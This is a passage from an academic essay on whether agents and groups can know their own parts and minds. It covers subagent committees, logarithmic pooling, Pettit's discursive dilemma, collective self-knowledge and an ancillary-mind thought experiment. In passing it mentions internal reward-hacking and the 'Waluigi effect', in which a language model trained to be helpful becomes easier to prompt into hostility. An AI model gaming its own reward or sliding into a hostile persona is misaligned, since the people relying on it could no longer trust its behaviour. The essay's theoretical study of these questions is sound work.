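The result depends on q, the amount by which staying sober tonight raises her estimate of the chance that she will stay sober on each of the other evenings. She gives up 10 by staying sober tonight and gains about 13.3 over the other three evenings if she stays sober on those too. She will therefore abstain if 13.3 × q is greater than 10, that is, if q is above 0.75. If she trusts her resolution that much, she keeps it. Otherwise she expects too little benefit from abstaining, so she drinks. In both cases, her record then justifies her expectation.

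Two women with identical desires could therefore have opposite self-models, and both could be right. Nobody could tell from their desires alone which of them would stay sober. The robot described earlier could never predict itself correctly, because it was wired to do the opposite of whatever it predicted, whereas the drinker has more than one prediction that would come true if she made it.

One objection is that when a drinker stays sober tonight, this is only evidence about what she will do tomorrow. If her character already determines what she will do tomorrow, she is giving up a drink just to get good news about herself. Ainslie would answer that tonight's choice does affect tomorrow's, because she will look back at it and adjust her confidence. But she can also look back and decide that tonight didn't count because it was her birthday, and the mechanism fails if she can excuse past lapses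 too easily.

Agency over time thus depends more on a self-model than agency at a single moment does. The stalking animal needs no record of what it did last week, but the drinker's interests can't bargain unless they share a record of what the drinker has done. Ismael makes the related point that remembering one's own past allows a person to make promises and carry out long plans.

An agent's self-model can help determine what the agent will do, but it has much less influence on how the agent's parts work. If believing that he will pass relaxes Carlos enough to raise his chance of passing from 20% to 35%, the belief has made itself more likely to be true, but it is still probably false. The robot's reports that its battery is low use little of the charge, so they do even less to make themselves true.

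### Are subagents only masks?

A simpler view is that the mind has no parts and is a single process with inconsistent preferences, whose conflicts determine behaviour. Plato's thirsty man, for example, would have one soul with two preferences about water. A person who speaks for "my ambitious part" is voicing a few of their preferences and ignoring the others. Speaking this way may be useful, but on this view there is no second agent.

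The drinker seems to support this view. Her two "interests" both come from one formula with one value of k, so a single process can produce the whole struggle. *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* mentions a suggestion that agents develop inconsistent preferences because such preferences protect against internal reward-hacking, in which a mind games its own measure of success. If so, inconsistent preferences could be useful to a single agent, which makes them poor evidence of several agents.

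According to *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, people often answer the same question differently when it is worded differently, but many correct themselves if they see both versions. In other cases, people realize that their behaviour makes no sense but carry on with it. These failures need an explanation, since people can usually change behaviour that isn't working. The part of the mind that produces the behaviour may not have, or may not be able to use, what the rest of the mind has learned.

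Habits are often slow to change even in a single process, so stubbornness alone doesn't reveal a subagent. Better evidence would be that part of the agent relies on separate information. Suppose a man is sure that his neighbour's old dog is harmless and would bet money on it. His fear still rises when the dog growls and falls when the dog is on a lead, and it fades only after months of uneventful meetings, whatever anyone tells him. The fear behaves as if it had its own estimate of the danger and updated it from its own evidence. Treating the fear as something with a belief and a goal predicts more than adding "dislikes dogs" to a list of his preferences.

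The hemispheres of a split-brain patient pass this test when experimenters keep them apart, because each acts on what only it has seen. A "lazy part" that has the same information as the rest of the mind and differs only in what it wants is probably a mask.

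## Whether an agent's behaviour reveals its parts

A man who is afraid of his neighbour's old dog might conclude, just from watching himself, that part of him keeps its own estimate of the danger. This method uses only a record of the whole agent's behaviour, without access to the parts. But many different sets of parts might produce the same record.

### A committee with vetoes

Economists and AI researchers often model an agent as having a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. They usually defend this with coherence theorems, which state roughly that an agent without a utility function wastes resources or lets others exploit it. For example, someone who would pay to swap A for B, B for C and C for A loses money on every round. Wentworth (2019) points out in *Why Subagents?* that an agent can avoid such losses without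 having a utility function.

His example is an agent that chooses pizza. It prefers pepperoni or mushroom to plain cheese, and prefers both toppings together to either one alone. But it never swaps pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse, because it prefers to keep whichever topping it has. An indifferent agent would swap in either direction if the swap were free. Nobody can drain money from this agent, because its preferences aren't circular.

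The agent behaves like a committee of two that changes the pizza only if neither member objects. One member cares only about having pepperoni, and the other only about having mushrooms. Wentworth argues that if there are finitely many outcomes and an agent's preferences don't run in a circle, some committee of utility maximizers with vetoes will make the same choices as the agent. The smallest such committee has one member for each ranking needed to reproduce the preferences, where the agent prefers one outcome to another only if every ranking agrees. Mathematicians call the number of rankings needed the order dimension, which is two for the pizza agent.

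Suppose such a committee tries to predict its own choices by assuming it has a single utility function. With these four pizzas, it could predict them correctly by giving pepperoni and mushroom the same utility and expecting to keep what it has in a tie. That solution fails in an example from *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023), where John and David share a pizza and swap it only if both prefer the new one. John gives mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy utilities of 2, 3 and 1, while David gives them 1, 2 and 3.

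The table compares their decisions with the predictions of two self-models. One ranks pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third. The other also puts pepperoni first but treats anchovy and mushroom as tied.

| Offered swap | What the pair does | Prediction with anchovy second | Prediction with anchovy and mushroom tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom for pepperoni | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
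| Mushroom for anchovy | Refuses (John's veto) | Accepts (wrong) | Refuses |
| Anchovy for pepperoni | Refuses (David's veto) | Accepts (wrong) | Accepts (wrong) |
| Pepperoni for mushroom | Refuses (both object) | Refuses | Refuses |
| Anchovy for mushroom | Refuses (David's veto) | Refuses | Refuses |
| Pepperoni for anchovy | Refuses (John's veto) | Refuses | Refuses |

No utility function predicts all six decisions. The pair never swaps anchovy for mushroom or pepperoni, or either of those for anchovy, so all three would need equal utility. But the pair does swap mushroom for pepperoni. Watching more choices would not fix this self-model, because it assumes the pair has a utility function.

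### Preferences that depend on the past

An agent's preferences may also depend on how it reached its present state. Wentworth imagines a traveller who prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. An observer sees only that the traveller is in New York, but a correct model has two New York states, one for each route. Since the traveller can't switch directly from one of these states to the other, they have no preference between them, and a committee with vetoes can represent their choices.

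Financial markets are a more important example. According to *Why Subagents?*, a market generally has no utility function because its behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders. If the cautious traders have done well, the market may hold different investments than if the bold ones had, even at the same prices, so an outsider who sees only prices will miss the difference.

A composite agent that watches itself may have an advantage over an outside observer, because remembering its past can partly make up for not seeing its own hidden state. But adding hidden states to a model until its predictions are correct shows only that something inside the agent differs, not which part the difference is in.

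Wentworth suggests that human behaviour approximates the choices of a committee of utility maximizers, and that this gives the idea of subagents in the mind a theoretical basis. The argument shows that a committee could produce the behaviour, not that one does. A single program that looked up each offer in a list of acceptable swaps would behave identically. To test the hypothesis, Wentworth imagines an AI that analyses a complete map of a brain's connections, rather than behaviour, and finds either one optimizer or several that negotiate. He would bet on several.

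### When the members make a deal

Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind about whether such committees would last. The vetoes leave both John and David worse off. They refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni, though both would be happier with pepperoni than with mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell argue that John and David should sign a contract in which each gives up a veto.

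Suppose John and David receive one offer on each of 100 evenings. On 20 evenings they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on 40 they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If both gave up their vetoes, David would lose as much as he gained. Instead, John gives up his veto on anchovy, and they toss a coin when they sign to decide whether David gives up his veto on pepperoni.

On average, they now make 20 swaps of each kind. They end up with anchovy as often as before, but 20 mushroom pizzas have in effect become pepperoni. David gains 2 on each swap of the first kind and loses 1 on each swap of the second, for a total gain of 20. John loses 1 on each swap of the first kind and gains 2 on each swap of the second, so he also gains 20.

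If David loses his veto, the pair ranks pepperoni over anchovy over mushroom. If he keeps it, the pair treats pepperoni and anchovy as tied and prefers both to mushroom. In either case, a single utility function now predicts all their choices. The deal therefore makes a simple self-model of the pair accurate, but it also removes the refusals that were evidence of two members. When the parts of a composite agent cooperate well, the agent may be easier to predict, but its parts may be harder to identify from its behaviour.

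The argument for such deals has gaps, and Wentworth and Lorell list several of them. John and David need similar beliefs about which offers will come, and negotiations can break down. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* states the central assumption, which is that a system nobody can exploit has a utility function only if it also never passes up certain gains. An agent that looks ahead can sometimes collect those gains without a contract. If the pair knows an offer of pepperoni will follow, it can accept anchovy for one evening and still have no general preference between the two. The deal also fails if one of the swaps is irreversible and leaves a member with no later chance to recover the loss.

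### Can an agent count its parts?

Before the contract, John and David's refusals reveal their pair of rankings to an observer who knows that there are exactly two members, that each has a veto, and that neither is indifferent between any two toppings. In the only pair that fits the table, one member ranks anchovy first, the other ranks it last, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

An observer who doesn't know how many members the committee has loses this certainty. A third member who preferred pepperoni to anchovy and anchovy to mushroom would never change a decision, because John or David already vetoes every swap that this member would veto. The committee could also have twenty members who each share John's or David's preferences. Its behaviour shows only that it has at least two members, and even that assumes the members use vetoes.

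Economists have found the same problem in models of a person as several "selves". Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler note that any pattern of choices can be explained by giving the person a separate ranking for every set of options. They propose using the fewest rankings that work and judging the explanation by how few it needs. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, show the stronger result that a multi-self model typically makes no testable predictions unless the researcher limits the number of selves, even if the researcher knows exactly how the selves combine their preferences. They conclude that researchers need reliable information about that number, which choices alone typically can't provide.

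### When pooling benefits every subagent

The committee models describe choices that are certain, while the model by Lee and colleagues, which treats each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes, also covers choices that vary. It multiplies the subagents' weighted probabilities, a rule called "logarithmic pooling" because it amounts to averaging the logarithms. The rule suits many neural networks, whose last step converts scores into probabilities. If a network computes those scores by adding up contributions from several components, the result is a logarithmic pool.

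With two outcomes, two different subagents can't both gain from pooling, but with three or more they sometimes can, as when the delivery robot's navigation and battery modules both gained from docking at a charger. Lee and colleagues give an exact formula for the gain of a subagent with distribution Pᵢ in a composite with distribution P:

gain = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ)

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and KL measures how much the composite's distribution differs from the subagent's. A subagent gains only if the composite is more decisive, meaning its entropy is lower, by enough to outweigh the difference between their distributions, so a subagent that is more decisive than the composite always loses.

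A plain weighted average of the subagents' probabilities can never make some subagents better off without making any worse off. It is equivalent to drawing lots to decide which subagent gets its way. An average of different distributions is more spread out than the individual distributions are on average, so the weighted sum of the subagents' gains is negative.

A subagent can also gain from joining a composite while one of its own subagents loses, as Lee and colleagues prove. For example, a person may benefit from joining a hard-working team even though the part of them that wants to sleep does not.

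### One agent, many sets of parts

Pooling fixes what a given set of subagents will do together, but the reverse does not hold. Lee and colleagues prove that if an agent gives every outcome some probability, it is possible to factor it into any number of distinct subagents. For two subagents with equal weights, the method is simple. Choose almost any distribution Q as one of them, as long as it gives every outcome some probability, and calculate the other as

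P₁(o) ∝ P(o)² / Q(o).

Suppose the robot docks 90% of the time, keeps driving 5% and stops 5%, so its odds are 18 : 1 : 1. The table shows two ways to factor these odds into subagents: a "driver" and a "stopper", or a "docker" and a "dodger" that tends to avoid docking. Expected welfare is the average logarithm of the probability that a subagent gives to the outcome.

| Subagent | Odds of docking, driving on and stopping | Probabilities | Expected welfare alone | Expected welfare in the robot |
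|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 72 : 16 : 1 | 81%, 18%, 1% | −0.53 | −0.50 |
| Stopper | 72 : 1 : 16 | 81%, 1%, 18% | −0.53 | −0.50 |
| Docker | 648 : 1 : 1 | 99.7%, 0.15%, 0.15% | −0.02 | −0.65 |
| Dodger | 1 : 2 : 2 | 20%, 40%, 40% | −1.05 | −1.54 |

Pooling two subagents with equal weights means multiplying their odds for each outcome and taking the square root. The driver and the stopper pool to 72 : 4 : 4, or 18 : 1 : 1. The docker and the dodger pool to √648 : √2 : √2, which is also 18 : 1 : 1. Both pairs therefore behave exactly like the robot.

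The driver and the stopper mostly agree and are both better off together, while the docker and the dodger want opposite things and are both worse off together. An observer can't tell from the robot's behaviour which pair it contains, or even whether its parts are cooperating or in conflict.

Behaviour also cannot refute most guesses about particular parts. Lee and colleagues prove that a theorist can choose some of the subagents in advance and still complete the set, as long as there is room for at least two more. Someone convinced that the robot contains a subagent that hates docking can therefore find a decomposition that includes one.

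Behaviour does rule out some combinations of subagents. If a subagent with any weight gives an outcome zero probability, the composite never produces that outcome. So if a robot sometimes stops, no subagent with any weight gives stopping zero probability. If it never stops, at least one does.

### Why knowledge of the parts needs internal evidence

Lee and colleagues' theorem suggests a limit on self-knowledge, though they do not apply it to that subject. If an agent's parts combine by logarithmic pooling, the agent can't work out what they are from its behaviour alone. Many sets of parts fit P exactly, so a longer record of behaviour only gives a more accurate estimate of P. The agent needs internal evidence, such as a reading of one part's state or a test that changes only one part.

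This inference is limited because the theorem covers only an agent's behaviour at one moment in one situation. Behaviour across many situations can reveal more if the parts stay the same throughout. The man's fear of the dog is informative because it changes when the dog growls but not when someone reassures him. Interpreting this pattern still requires an assumption about what each part can learn. If every part could change in any way from one situation to the next, some set of parts would again fit any record of behaviour.

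The split-brain experimenters could work out which hemisphere had chosen the shovel without such an assumption, because they knew which hemisphere had received each picture. The patient had only his own behaviour to go on.

The parts can also change while the behaviour stays almost the same. Lee and colleagues consider a language model made of several "personas". If someone gives a helpful persona more weight but keeps the model's overall behaviour close to what it was, either other personas that lean the same way must lose weight or personas that lean the opposite way must gain some. They prove this for small changes and offer it as an explanation of the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to be helpful makes it easier to prompt into being hostile.

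They caution that a persona in this sense is a component of a probability model and might not match any mechanism in a real network. The same is true of the robot's driver and stopper. Evidence from inside the robot might show that neither exists and that a single program docks 90% of the time.

### A theory of agents made of agents

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit thinks that human minds have parts and that describing them requires better mathematics. In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018), he proposes that subsystems of the mind track variables such as hunger or social status and prompt action when these depart from a desired level. These subsystems interact to produce a person's decisions, which need not maximize anything. Kulveit compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose again and again whether to cooperate. Each player may have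 clear goals, but the sequence of joint results might not fit any utility function.

On this view, some behaviour reveals more about the parts than other behaviour does. When people exchange stocks for money, one subsystem may be mostly in control, so they look like a single consistent agent. When they trade off money, free time and friendship, different subsystems are involved, and many people trade these at very different rates in different situations. Kulveit calls inferring the subsystems' goals from their interactions "inverse game theory". The results on non-uniqueness suggest that this will succeed only with firm assumptions about how many parts there are and how they interact.

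In a 2024 essay, written as a conversation with the AI model Claude, Kulveit calls for a general theory of "hierarchical agency", in which agents consist of other agents. He wants the theory to describe the whole and its parts as the same kind of mathematical object, so that a company and its employees would both be agents. It should also let each level have its own beliefs and goals about the other levels, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal.

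In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), an interview with Filan, Kulveit argues that existing theories fall short of this. Game theory works well for agents on the same level, such as two people or two countries. Social choice theory describes how members' preferences combine into a group decision, but the result is typically something like a contract rather than another agent. Social choice theory also has no easy way to describe the group's influence on its members.

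Kulveit's example of that influence is a cult. Its members approve of what they are doing and their utility functions match the cult's, yet they seem to have lost some of their agency to the group. In a family that works well, by contrast, membership gives people more power to pursue their own goals. An observer who saw only that the whole and its parts agreed could not tell these cases apart.

Lee and colleagues' model meets one of Kulveit's requirements, because the composite and its subagents are all probability distributions. A group of subagents can replace a single subagent without changing the composite if the group's pooled distribution is the same as that subagent's. But the model takes the subagents as given, so it doesn't describe a whole that tries to change its parts, as the cult example requires.

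One commenter on Kulveit's essay rejects the project's starting point, writing that a human mind is "modeled very poorly" as a collection of agents. The commenter says that this idea is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists, and that brains and future AI systems have separate components but these are not much like agents. The non-uniqueness theorem gives this objection some support. If almost any agent can be factored into subagents, factoring the human mind this way is no evidence that it contains them. But the theorem is just as much of a problem for the view that subagents are only masks worn by a single process, since behaviour that fits one process also fits many sets of parts.

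The commenter also complains that the idea isn't very useful. Usefulness is a fair standard, and it is close to Dennett's test of whether a model makes prediction easier, which Kulveit also uses. John and David's committee meets that standard. If their menu had 20 toppings, there would be 380 possible swaps, and their two rankings would predict the answer to every one. That is a good reason to use the committee model even if a single program makes the choices. But someone who wanted to change the program would need to know how it works, and the two rankings might not correspond to anything inside it.

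## Whether a group can know its own mind

An observer who wonders whether the pizza committee really has two members can talk to them. Companies, courts and governments are also composite agents whose members can say what they believe and want. But a group that questions every member and adds up the answers may fail to learn what it believes and wants as a group, even when all the members are honest and reason perfectly.

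### A committee that contradicts itself

The philosopher Philip Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, imagines employees who own their company and have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for protection against electric shocks. They agree to give it up if, and only if, the danger is serious, the protection would work and they can bear the loss. Suppose there are three of them, and they vote as follows:

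| Member | Is the danger serious? | Would the protection work? | Can we bear the loss? | Should we give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cora | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent. Ann, for example, votes against giving up the rise because she thinks the protection wouldn't work. But the group accepts all three conditions by two votes to one and unanimously rejects what follows from them.

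Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. The group can follow its members' opinions on every question and contradict itself, or it can stay consistent by overruling them on at least one. If the members vote only on the conditions and the group derives its decision from those votes, it gives up the pay rise, although no member thinks it should. If they keep the vote on the pay rise, the group has to reverse its view on one of the conditions, and the votes don't show which. Requiring unanimity would remove the contradiction, but the group would have no view on any of the conditions.

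Legal scholars had already identified the problem in courts with several judges. It arises when a majority accepts each premise but no majority accepts all of them. Suppose three judges vote on two premises, and each judge is equally likely to hold any of the four possible combinations of views. The problem then arises in 6 cases out of 64, or about 9%, and the figure approaches 25% for very large courts. Real judges' views are not random, so this shows only that the problem need not be rare.

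Some voting rules count all members equally and settle every question in the same way, from the members' views on that question alone. In 2002 Pettit and the philosopher Christian List proved that no such rule can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements for every combination of consistent opinions the members might hold. The theorem doesn't apply if the group votes on the conditions and deduces the conclusion, because that procedure treats the conditions differently from the conclusion.

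### Why a group needs a record of its judgements

Groups seldom vote on a whole argument at once. Suppose the employees decide in January that the danger is serious, in March that the protection would work, and in May that they can bear the loss. In June someone proposes giving up the pay rise, and all three vote against it. Each of them could know their own opinions perfectly, and everyone else's opinion of the proposal, and still not notice the contradiction. The June vote conflicts with the three earlier results, so nobody can find the contradiction without a record of those results.

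This is why List and Pettit conclude that a group agent must keep track of its own past judgements. An agent has to be reasonably consistent for anyone to reason with it or rely on what it has said, and the members' individual consistency doesn't make the group consistent. *Groups that Fly Blind* (Peterson 2022) describes a later version of Pettit's argument, in which a group needs feedback about its existing commitments so that its members can find and correct inconsistencies. Pettit uses the term "collectivizing reason" for imposing consistency on the group's views by overriding some of its members' views.

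This requires only a small self-model. The employees need a minutes book that records their three earlier decisions and the rule connecting them to the pay rise, and somebody has to consult it before each vote. The book can leave out the members' minds, much as Ismael's ship's map leaves out the crew. A survey of the members' opinions about the pay rise would be misleading, because all three would say no even though the group's answer is yes if it is bound by its earlier decisions.

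Pettit takes groups that collectivize reason to be agents with minds of their own. The dilemma supports this less strongly than it may seem. Anyone who knows how the members voted on the conditions, and that the group deduces its conclusion from those votes, can work out what the group will decide. So the group's view of the pay rise depends entirely on its members and its procedure, even though no member holds that view.

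*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests the question empirically using court rulings. It examines whether reasons that a majority of a court's judges supported have more force as precedent than stated premises that only a minority supported. Equal force would suggest that the court had a mind of its own, but the test found no gap between the court's attitudes and those of its members.

Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a different difficulty. Individuals are supposed to become a group agent by committing to reason as a group, but it is hard to see how they could make that commitment unless they already were one. Perhaps they can start with individual decisions. Ann, Ben and Cora could each decide, for their own reasons, to follow a chairperson who checks the minutes, and together those decisions would make the group consistent.

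### Answering by settling the question

A group can't learn from its minutes what it believes about a question it has never considered. In *Transparent Self-Knowledge for Groups*, the philosopher Lukas Schwengerer proposes that groups can use the method Evans described for individuals, who find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. If someone asks the employees whether they believe the wiring is dangerous, they can inspect the wiring, discuss it and vote. In settling whether the wiring is dangerous, they also find out what they believe about it. Philosophers call such theories transparency accounts, because the believer looks through the belief to the world.

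Schwengerer favours a version by the philosopher Alex Byrne, who reduces the method to a rule:

If p, believe that you believe that p.

Suppose the employees conclude that the wiring is dangerous and then apply the rule. They now believe that they believe the wiring is dangerous. That second belief is true even if the wiring is safe, because they had to believe the wiring was dangerous before they could try to apply the rule. The rule therefore protects them from error about their own belief.

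One of Schwengerer's three arguments for applying transparency accounts to groups concerns what members experience when a group reports its own attitudes. If a man says he believes it is raining, it is usually odd to ask how he knows that he believes it. It is less odd to ask the same kind of question when Apple announces that it intends to release a new iPhone. A spokesperson could answer that the board discussed whether it could improve on the last model and agreed that it could. The members involved would all give roughly this answer, which cites the procedure that formed the intention. The argument requires only that Apple's members agree on a description of their experiences, not that Apple itself has any.

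Schwengerer argues that a transparency account is economical because it needs no special faculty for looking inwards, only abilities that the group already needs to learn about the world. Researchers who think individuals have such a faculty can look for it in the brain or in the development of children. In a group they would find only members, their relations and their actions, so it is unclear where they would start. Schwengerer concedes that a theory in which groups infer their attitudes from their own behaviour is equally economical.

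The argument from explanatory power starts from the observation that people usually accept a sincere group's word about what it believes or intends, and find it strange if a group that is working properly can't tell them. Byrne's rule could explain this authority, since it produces true beliefs about oneself and works only for the believer. But the explanation applies to groups only if it succeeds for individuals and if groups resemble individuals in the relevant ways. Byrne's rule requires only that groups can recognize facts and draw inferences. Matthew Boyle's rival account, in which a belief by its nature includes implicit knowledge of that belief, requires a closer resemblance.

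Schwengerer considers none of the arguments decisive alone, but thinks that together they make a reasonable case. The Apple example fits the theory less well than he suggests, though. Under Evans's method, Apple would consider whether a new iPhone was worth making. Looking up what the board agreed is instead a way of finding out about Apple, and a journalist with a copy of the minutes could do it just as well. *Inferential collective self-knowledge* accepts something like this, since it holds that a group infers that it has an attitude from the process that produced the attitude.

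Looking up a past decision and deciding the question again can also give different answers. The employees' earlier decisions commit them to giving up the pay rise, but all three reject it in a fresh vote. They have to know which procedure is theirs before they can use it to find out what they believe. And if someone replaces Cora, a new vote will show what the group believes now, which may not be the belief it has been acting on. The transparency method seems to work best when a group has a fixed procedure and a new question.

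In that situation the group has an advantage over the journalist. She can predict the vote, perhaps very accurately, but only the members can hold it. The group has some authority over the facts it reports, like the jury that makes up its mind by giving its verdict.

A group lacks this authority over some facts about itself. A board can't find out whether it is closed-minded by voting. Schwengerer suggests in *Collective Vice and Collective Self-Knowledge* that groups can instead generate evidence about their vices through discussions among their members. For example, the board could discuss how it would respond to an outsider who criticized its favourite project, and draw conclusions from what its members said. This takes much longer than a vote, and closed-minded members may well misjudge how they would respond.

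### The two scientists

In all these methods, some member of the group learns what the group thinks. Schwengerer (2020), in *Towards Collective Self-knowledge*, argued that a group might know its own mind even if none of its members did. He adapted an example by the philosopher Alexander Bird, and it goes as follows:

1. Dr X, a physicist, works alone on showing that p is true. Dr Y, a mathematician, works alone on proving that if p is true, then q is true.
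2. Before either of them knows how the work will turn out, they write the rest of their paper together. It contains the short step from their two results to q. It also contains a plan for research on a further question, r, which the group intends to pursue if q is true.
3. They tell an assistant to publish the paper if, and only if, both of them send in their results.
4. Both succeed and send in their results, and the assistant publishes the paper.

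X and Y have no other contact with each other or with the assistant. Neither knows that the other has succeeded, so neither knows that q has been proved or that the plan for r now applies. The assistant has read the paper but doesn't understand q or r. The published paper announces that the group intends to study r, but no member believes that the group intends this.

Schwengerer thinks the group nevertheless has this intention and knows it does. He thinks so because the announcement seems authoritative. A reader might question the scientists' sincerity, but it would be inappropriate to reply that they were sincere and mistaken about their own intentions.

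Peterson disagrees, arguing that readers would trust the announcement only because they assumed X and Y had talked to each other. Once they heard the whole story, they would be much less sure that the group knew anything about its plans. Groups also start with less authority than individuals, because many people doubt that a group has mental states beyond those of its members.

His main objection is that the supposed self-knowledge does nothing. If the group knew that it intended to study r, this knowledge should affect its decisions. But X, Y and the assistant don't believe that the group has this intention, so none of them reasons from it or plans around it. If someone asked them about it, they would shrug, whereas a woman who knows that she intends to buy groceries will insist that she does, even if she can't explain how she knows.

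Peterson also doubts that the intention exists, because at the time of publication nobody in the group is going to act on it. He thinks the group is only in a position to form it. He compares the group to a researcher who will study the causes of a disease once she has confirmed that the disease is real. She could easily look up the confirmation, but until she does, she does not intend to begin the study, so there is no such intention for her to know about.

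### Can a group know what its members don't?

Peterson concludes from this that groups never have self-knowledge that all their members lack. He tests this claim against the two most popular theories of how a group can know something its members don't.

In one of them, a group believes a claim when its members jointly accept it, meaning that they openly express their willingness to treat it as the group's view. They need not believe it themselves. For example, the members of a philosophy department might jointly accept that Jane Smith is the best applicant when each privately thinks only that the administration is most likely to approve her. The department then has a belief about Smith that none of its members has. But the members know what the department has accepted, because they have all just taken part in a deliberate decision. Such a group can differ from its members about the world,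 but it is hard to see how it could know something about its own beliefs that they didn't.

The other theory, Bird's, is that the scientific community knows the result in a published paper even after everyone who read it has died or forgotten it, because others can still find and use the paper. Peterson objects that an agent that knows what it believes should be able to evaluate and revise that belief, and a community can't do so while the only trace of the belief is an unread paper. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey raises a similar problem about action. If a forgotten paper showed that a cancer drug was safe, Bird's theory seems to imply that scientists who had never heard of the paper would be rational to approve the drug, even though they would be making a lucky guess.

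The dispute affects how far groups can be held responsible for their actions. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a court had to decide whether BP had been negligent or had wilfully ignored risks it knew about. Peterson argues that a group that doesn't know why it acts has less control over its actions and so is less responsible for them, though still responsible to some degree.

The best reply comes from Schwengerer (2024), in *Self-Knowledge in Joint Acceptance Accounts*, and it begins with a large concession. He accepts that a group can't know its own attitude unless its members know what they have jointly accepted. He denies that this is enough. In his account, a group knows that it has an attitude if three conditions hold:

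- The members who make the group's decisions jointly accept that the group has the attitude.
- They do so because they believe that they jointly accepted the attitude itself.
- The group really does have the attitude.

Suppose Apple's directors agree to release a new phone. Each of them knows what they agreed. If Apple's intentions come up, they can use this knowledge to agree on a further statement, that Apple intends to release a new phone. Apple knows its own intention only after they agree on that statement. Schwengerer argues that this method is reliable because one director might misremember the decision, but it is hard to imagine all of them being wrong about it. The method also leaves room for self-deception, since the directors can avoid ever discussing Apple's intentions as a group.

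This reply does show that the members of a group may know something about the group that the group doesn't know about itself. But it doesn't help with the case of the two scientists. Neither believes that they have accepted the plan to study r, except on a condition that may never be met, so their group fails the second test. The reply also matters little to the question of responsibility. If every director of an oil company knew that the board had accepted a dangerous plan, a court would hardly excuse the company because the board had never formally agreed that this was its plan. Schwengerer himself says that a group has no excuse for failing to reflect when self-knowledge is so easy to get.

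Changing the example so that the announcement does something may be a better way to answer Peterson's main objection. Suppose the scientists' laboratory has a program that reads the research plans in each published paper, adds up their costs, and cancels any plan the group can't afford. X and Y still don't know that the group plans to study r. But the group's statement of its intention now affects what the group does, and can even lead it to drop the intention. The example therefore meets the condition that separated a distributed self-model from scattered facts, which is that something in the system can use the combined information.

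The self-knowledge in this version is very limited, because the program can compare costs but can't consider whether r is worth studying. Peterson would probably also object that the group isn't aware of its intention, since he holds that self-knowledge requires awareness. If awareness means conscious experience, this requirement may be too strict for any group to meet. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2018) accepts that companies, courts and states can be agents, but uses integrated information theory to argue tentatively that they have no conscious experience. If awareness means only that the information is available for reasoning and control, it comes in degrees, and the modified laboratory has a little of it.

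### One computer and 200 robots

The employees and the scientists are clearly separate people, so there is no doubt about what counts as a member's knowledge. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023), in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, consider a system in which this is unclear. They call it an ancillary mind, an idea they take from Ann Leckie's science fiction novel *Ancillary Justice*. A computer called Aleph orbits a planet and is in constant contact by satellite with ten platoons of 20 humanoid robots on the surface, labelled A1 to J20. Schwitzgebel and Nelson assume that computers can have minds and that the number of minds depends on how information flows.

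If the robots only send raw camera images for Aleph to process, the system has one mind. If Aleph only relays messages and the robots do all the thinking, there are 200 minds. If both think but exchange messages that carry little information, there are 201. And if the signals are so fast and rich that it hardly matters where processing happens, there is again one mind, spread over 201 places. The puzzling cases are in between, where the connections are fast and direct but not quite enough to make the system clearly one mind.

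Suppose Platoon A looks at a field of red and blue flowers. Sixteen of its robots represent the field as 50% blue, and the other four represent it as 70% blue. Aleph could combine their reports in several ways:

| Method | What Aleph represents |
|---|---|
| The most common view wins | The field is 50% blue |
| Weighted average | The field is 54% blue, since 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 70 = 54 |
| Degrees of confidence | An 80% chance that the field is 50% blue and a 20% chance that it is 70% blue |

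Any of these methods might do for describing the field, but they differ a great deal as a basis for self-knowledge. The first method hides that four robots disagreed. The average is a figure that no robot holds, and Aleph would get the same 54% if all 20 robots agreed on it. Only the last method preserves the split, but Aleph would still need to remember that the percentages came from counting robots.

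Aleph then sends its result back. If the most common view wins, the result confirms the view of sixteen robots in Platoon A and corrects four others. Those four might switch to 50% or compromise on 60%. The other nine platoons have never seen the field, so the figure is new to them.

Control can be just as mixed. Robot A1 may form a plan of strength 3.4 to pick one flower while receiving a plan of strength 2.6 from Aleph to pick another. The stronger plan wins, wherever it came from, so neither Aleph nor the robot is in charge.

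### Introspection or conversation?

Suppose robot A3 was one of the four, and the correction should have moved it from 70% to 60%. Aleph can predict this but can't be sure, because the signal may have been noisy or A3 may also have received corrections from its neighbours. So Aleph queries A3, which returns its current figure.

Whether this is introspection depends on which mind A3's figure belongs to, because introspection means representing one's own mind. If the system is one mind, Aleph's query is part of that mind's examination of its own perceptions. If there are 201 minds, one of them is asking another a question. If the system is in between, there is no fact about how many minds there are, and so no fact about whether the query is introspection or communication. In that case, even an engineer who knew every signal that passed between Aleph and A3 could not say which it was.

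For the delivery robot, it was enough to specify whether a claim about self-knowledge was about the navigation module or the whole robot. That may not be possible for the ancillary mind, because it is unclear where one system with a mind ends and another begins.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson also describe a case in which a process is clearly both conversation and introspection. Suppose Aleph and each robot are definitely separate minds, and the whole system is a further mind that contains them. Aleph asks Platoon A about the flowers. Fifteen robots answer that the field is 70% blue, and five answer that it is 60% blue. Through this conversation the larger mind introspects, representing that three-quarters of its thinking in Platoon A favours the higher figure and one-quarter the lower. Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest that the larger mind might experience its members' disagreement as ambivalence.

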